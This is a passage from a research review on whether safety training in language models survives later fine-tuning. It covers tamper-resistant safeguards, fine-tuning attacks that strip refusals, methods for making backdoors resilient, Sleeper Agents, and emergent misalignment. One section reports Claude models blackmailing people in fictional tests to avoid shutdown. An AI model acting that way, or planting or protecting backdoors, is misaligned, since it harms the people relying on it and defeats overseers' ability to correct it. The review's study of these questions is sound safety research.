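| Llama-3.1-8B, as released | 75.4%, 71.2% | 63.3%, 68.5% | 2.4%, 44.8% |
| with 256 safety examples | 85.7%, 74.8% | 77.6%, 67.3% | 24.5%, 58.8% |
| with 10,000 safety examples | 59.6%, 67.6% | 42.1%, 49.4% | 11.0%, 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, as released | 63.6%, 57.9% | 32.7%, 60.3% | 4.5%, 9.1% |
| with 256 safety examples | 72.4%, 69.4% | 18.7%, 52.1% | 0.1%, 21.2% |
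| with 10,000 safety examples | 67.5%, 57.6% | 24.5%, 34.2% | 2.5%, 16.7% |

At 100 examples, adaptive SAM helped substantially in Qwen but only modestly in Llama. At 5,000 examples, its advantage had disappeared in the released Qwen model and shrunk in the other two Qwen versions. In the two Llama versions with extra safety training, the gap between adaptive SAM and ordinary fine-tuning stayed about the same, although the attack success rate was high in both cases. LoRA protected refusals better in every comparison, but its protection also weakened as the data grew.

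LoRA's lead suggests that restricting the update matters more here than finding a flat region. The comparison isn't exact, because the methods used different batch sizes and LoRA used a higher learning rate. Adaptive SAM optimizes for flatness only in the loss on the Alpaca examples, so any benefit to refusals is indirect.

Like gentler training settings, these methods help only if whoever fine-tunes the model chooses to use them, whereas flatness built in during pretraining or unlearning comes with the published weights.

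### Flatness protects unwanted behaviour too

A sharpness-aware method works on any loss, so it can also protect a behaviour that a developer would want to remove. A backdoor is an implanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Developers can often remove backdoors by fine-tuning on clean data. Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024), in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, found that this fine-tuning easily pushes a model out of the region of weight space where the backdoor works.

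They then made backdoors that lasted longer, using methods developed to stop networks from forgetting old tasks. Adding a sharpness-aware optimiser, so that the backdoors lay in a flatter region, made them last even longer. Because they added flatness to a method that already resisted fine-tuning, the result doesn't show how long a backdoor would last with flatness alone.

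## Which learned behaviours have survived deliberate retraining?

A behaviour can survive retraining for reasons unrelated to flatness. The model may lack the knowledge that the new behaviour needs, the retraining data may never trigger the old behaviour, or retraining may be too short. These reasons explain most of the best-known cases, and the researchers who reported those cases rarely measured flatness.

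### Training against simulated fine-tuning

A developer can try to make a safeguard last by attacking it during training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call their version of this idea TAR. They first made Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn hazardous knowledge with an ordinary method. They then repeated three steps 750 times:

1. Fine-tune copies of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
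2. Measure how well the safeguard still works in the copies.
3. Compute the gradient of that measure at the copies' weights and apply it to the original weights, along with a second gradient that preserves general ability.

TAR has the same structure as SAM, but its trial change to the weights is a short fine-tuning run instead of a single step, so training concentrates on the paths an attacker is likely to follow.

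The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%. The last column is an average over 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. RMU is the unlearning method that scrambles activations on hazardous text.

| Safeguard | General knowledge | Hazardous biology, before attack | After attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
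| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

TAR preserved most of the unlearning, but the model's general-knowledge score fell by more than 12 points. It protected refusals much less. After five kinds of attack, 63.9% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% against the ordinary model.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested the published TAR model by running three of the original attacks five times each with different random seeds. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy to about 45%. In the retest, the best run of each attack exceeded 60%. An average over attacks understates the risk because an attacker can repeat a run and keep the best result.

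The hazardous knowledge also largely returned when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on text whose content the unlearning was not meant to remove. This text shouldn't have taught the model anything hazardous, so the model must have kept much of that knowledge after the unlearning.

Neither team measured flatness directly, but Qi and colleagues plotted the length of the gradient during the attacks. In runs where the safeguard held, the first few gradients were extremely large and the loss jumped. They suspect the large updates that resulted damaged the model, because runs that stayed stable recovered most of the lost accuracy. TAR's protection therefore seems to have come partly from steepness in the attacker's loss. Tamirisa and colleagues had noticed a similar problem during development, when one version of their training objective raised the attacker's loss only for the first few steps.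 They changed the objective to prevent this, apparently without complete success.

The re-evaluation covered a second safeguard, RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal representation of harmful material towards random noise. Its developers had reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples, some runs left the model almost as harmful as an unprotected one. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples also undid most of the protection.

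### How long an attack has to run

Attackers had more freedom in later tests. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models against nine kinds of tampering. For each model and kind of tampering, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general exam. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, every model's worst result was above 0.74. For undefended models with seven or eight billion weights, it was between 0.86 and 0.90. Preliminary tests on models with 32 and 70 billion weights gave similar figures.

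The published TAR model's worst score was 0.12 lower than the same model's without TAR. But the TAR model scored about 0.18 on the general exam before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the model without TAR.

Some defences performed much better against a weaker attack, limited to 64 steps on data that was 2% harmful. After Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against this attack, it reduced the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, every defended model in this comparison scored at least 0.82, so testing only against the weaker attack would have made the safeguard seem durable.

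Independent testers tend to find defences less durable than the developers do. Hossain and colleagues cite a review in which developers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of retraining steps, while independent testers had confirmed resistance to several hundred at most.

*TamperTest*, another benchmark, tracks safety throughout the fine-tuning run and combines the measurements into one score. This can distinguish a safeguard that fails after ten steps from one that fails after 1,000, even if both models end up equally harmful.

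### Knowledge the model never learned

The longest-lasting safeguard so far keeps knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first removed documents containing several terms linked to dangerous biology, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions without answer options, but performed normally on unrelated subjects.

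The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining did.

Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of hazardous material, but it gave the filtered models no hazardous knowledge.

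A small example shows why a model's inability to answer questions survives retraining longer when the knowledge is absent than when it is suppressed. Suppose a model's answer to question i is s × aᵢ, where aᵢ stores one fact, s is a switch shared by all the questions, and the correct answer is always 1. There are 1,000 questions, and an attacker trains the model on ten of them with a squared loss.

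- If the knowledge is suppressed, every aᵢ is 1 and s is 0. Changing aᵢ has no effect while s is zero, so the first step changes only s. By the end of training s has risen to about 0.96, and all 1,000 answers are nearly correct.
- If the knowledge is absent, every aᵢ is 0 and s is 1. Training raises the aᵢ of the ten questions it uses, and the other 990 answers stay at zero.

Real facts overlap, so a filtered model can learn something about questions outside its training set. But an attacker can't restore all the missing information with a single change, and has to supply it.

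O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure flatness, and missing knowledge is enough to explain their result. They also point out that 10,000 steps isn't much training. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and someone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to obtain than computing power, since the hazardous-knowledge datasets and tests used in this research cost over $200,000 to make.

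Filtering has limits even for knowledge. The filtered models could still use hazardous information when the prompt supplied it, and no safeguard in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with such a prompt.

Filtering pretraining data doesn't seem to work on dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues also tested another group's models, which had been pretrained on data with toxic and other harmful text removed. These models weren't consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. The researchers suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for propensities such as toxicity or a willingness to comply, which need no precise knowledge. A model that has never seen a harmful answer can still learn from a few examples to stop refusing.

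### Behaviours that the retraining never triggers

The best-known case of an unwanted behaviour surviving retraining comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and persisted most in the largest models. In a similar experiment with a different trigger, adversarial training stopped the bad behaviour only on prompts without the trigger.

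The retraining data didn't contain the trigger, which alone could explain why the behaviour persisted. Suppose a model's output is w₁ + w₂t, where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. On prompts without the trigger, the output depends only on w₁, so the gradient for w₂ is zero. Training can therefore leave w₂ unchanged however long it runs, even if a tiny change in w₂ would destroy the triggered behaviour. Survival under such training is not evidence of flatness, which Hubinger and colleagues didn't measure.

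In a real network, the normal and triggered behaviours share weights, so training on clean data can disturb the triggered one. Pham and colleagues found that such training easily removed ordinary backdoors. How well a backdoor survives may depend partly on flatness, because clean training moves the shared weights.

Researchers later tried to remove triggered behaviours without knowing the trigger. In latent adversarial training, they alter a model's internal activations until it produces the unwanted behaviour, then train it to behave well despite the alteration. This gives the optimiser a gradient that prompts without the trigger don't provide. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues reported in 2024 that a targeted version of the method made backdoors easier to remove. These behaviours therefore persisted only under retraining that failed to activate them.

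### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that narrow training can cause, and it has no hidden trigger. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that adding a rank-one matrix to one weight matrix of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model is enough to cause it. The share of misaligned answers was 9.5% after training on bad sports advice, 16% after bad medical advice and 21.5% after bad financial advice, and over 99.5% of the answers were still coherent.

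Emergent misalignment spreads widely but is easy to correct. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) found that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore normal behaviour. The model still had most of what it needed to behave well, as do models whose refusals return after ten safety examples.

Editing a model's activations after training may work less well than retraining. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a set of activation directions linked to the character a model adopts. A model fine-tuned with these directions removed throughout gave no broadly misaligned answers. Removing them after ordinary fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, so by then it no longer depended on those directions alone.

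The method may be less selective than the first result suggests. The score for the narrow task also fell, from 0.902 to zero. The study measured both behaviours on the same scale, so anything that improved the model's answers in general would have lowered both scores. Blocking weight updates along the same directions had no effect, with 26.6% of answers misaligned compared with 26.7% without the block. This resembles Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that filtering weight updates through a supposed safety subspace gives poor protection.

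### Does the noise-tolerant solution persist?

Turner, Soligo and colleagues tested noise tolerance and persistence together in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. After ordinary training, it gave misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions and bad advice on about 60% of medical ones. They call this the general solution.

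Adding a penalty for changing the model's answers outside medicine produced a narrow solution, a model that gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but no misaligned answers to the general questions.

They then disturbed each learned update x with noise y at right angles to it:

x′ = √(1 − ε²)x + εy,

where ε sets the amount of noise. As ε increased, the loss on the medical training data rose faster for the narrow solution. This happened with all three types of update they tried, which were a constant vector added to the activations and LoRA updates of rank 1 and rank 32. When they removed the penalty and continued training the narrow model, it turned into the general one. The solution that tolerated noise better was also the one that training returned to.

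This result is rare direct evidence that noise tolerance and persistence can go together, but the persistence test favoured the general solution. The continued training still rewarded bad medical advice, and the general solution had a lower loss on that data. The narrow model had settled where it did only because of the penalty. For example, if the loss is (x − 1)² and the penalty is x², training settles at x = 0.5, where the loss still has a slope. Without the penalty, training moves x to 1. The narrow solution would have had such a slope even in a region with very little curvature.

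The noise formula also shrinks the original update, leaving only 80% of it at ε = 0.6. The narrow solutions typically needed larger updates to reach their lowest loss, so shrinking them may have caused some of the damage counted as an effect of noise. This matters mainly at high noise levels, because the update shrinks by only 0.5% at ε = 0.1.

In the discussion of the post, the researchers suggest that the general solution has an advantage because a narrow model has to distinguish medical questions from others, and any uncertainty lowers the probability it assigns to the bad answer that training rewards. A generally misaligned model doesn't need to make this distinction. If this is right, the general solution's simplicity could explain both its noise tolerance and its persistence, without one causing the other.

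The general solution's stability under continued bad training did not make it hard to correct. OpenAI's researchers reversed this kind of broad misalignment with a few hundred harmless examples, though in different models. A fairer test of resistance to correction would be to train the narrow and general models on the same good advice and count how many examples each needed.

### Do models rebound towards pretraining?

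According to another theory, safety training doesn't last because models tend to return to their pretraining behaviour. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji et al., 2024) calls this tendency elasticity and divides it into resistance and rebound. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour during alignment training. Rebound is an aligned model's quick return to that behaviour when it is trained in the opposite direction.

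Their theory treats training as data compression. A pretraining dataset is vastly larger than an alignment dataset, so it should influence the model much more. According to Bach and colleagues' summary, the theory predicts that more deeply aligned models revert faster, because they have moved further from a stable state.

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues took an earlier and a later version of a model from the same alignment process and trained each on the other's data. Training the later version on the earlier version's data gave the lower loss in every model and dataset they tried, and they concluded that undoing alignment is easier than adding it. But training loss also depends on how predictable the data are. If the earlier dataset had more predictable wording, its loss would be lower even if both changes were equally difficult.

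The evidence for rebound has a similar weakness. Models trained on more well-behaved examples started with better scores, then deteriorated faster when trained on bad examples. Suppose one model starts with a safety score of 95 and another with 75, and 100 steps of harmful training reduce both to 15. The first loses 80 points and the second 60, but the difference in starting scores is enough to explain this, without any special attraction to the pretraining state. The evidence would be stronger if a heavily aligned model ended up less safe than a lightly aligned one after the same harmful training.

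Other experiments don't show a consistent rebound. After Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmless examples, the version previously trained on 10,000 safety examples kept more of its refusals than the version trained on 256. Hossain and colleagues compared pretrained models with their fully trained versions after the same attacks. Under malicious attacks, the fully trained Qwen3-4B had an average harmfulness of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the pretrained version, so the later training seems to have left some protection. In the Llama models, both versions refused about equally often, but the fully trained ones usually scored as more harmful, mainly because they wrote better answers.

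The image of an elastic force can also mislead, because a network's weights stay where they are until someone changes them, and the direction of the change depends on the new data. Pretraining affects which behaviours are easy to learn, so a short training run may well bring back an old one, but the same model may learn a different behaviour just as easily from other data. The experiments on elasticity compare losses and behaviour scores, which don't show how flat the region around an aligned model is.

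### Good behaviour under later training

Anthropic offers a related explanation for why its Claude models sometimes blackmailed people in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that safety training had mostly covered ordinary chats, so in unfamiliar situations the models fell back on expectations from pretraining, including stories about badly behaved AI. In one test scenario, the models misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. This kind of reversion requires no retraining, because the safety training never covered the situation.

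Researchers trained a base model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about well-behaved AI systems. With a large, well-constructed set of documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. They then took four versions of a smaller model, three of which had trained on documents about the principles, and gave them all further reinforcement learning. The benefits of the documents lasted through this training, and the models' behaviour continued to improve.

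The improvement lasted through later training, but that training pushed in the same direction as the earlier training. Kutasov and colleagues chose reinforcement learning tasks that targeted harmlessness, so nothing in the experiment rewarded the old misbehaviour. They don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit flaws in its scoring if its training tasks encourage this. They didn't measure flatness, and the direction of the later training is enough to explain this persistence.

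Earlier training can also have a lasting effect by changing what a model learns later. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could still adopt different values if they had been trained on different documents. The documents' effect therefore survived the alignment training, although that training wasn't designed to remove it.

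OpenAI reports that using reinforcement learning to train models to show beneficial traits made them harder to steer into misbehaviour with harmful prompts and fine-tuning. OpenAI thinks the training reinforced broad patterns of good behaviour. This comes closer to testing deliberate retraining than Anthropic's experiment does, but the models were only harder to steer than other models, and a determined attacker might still succeed.
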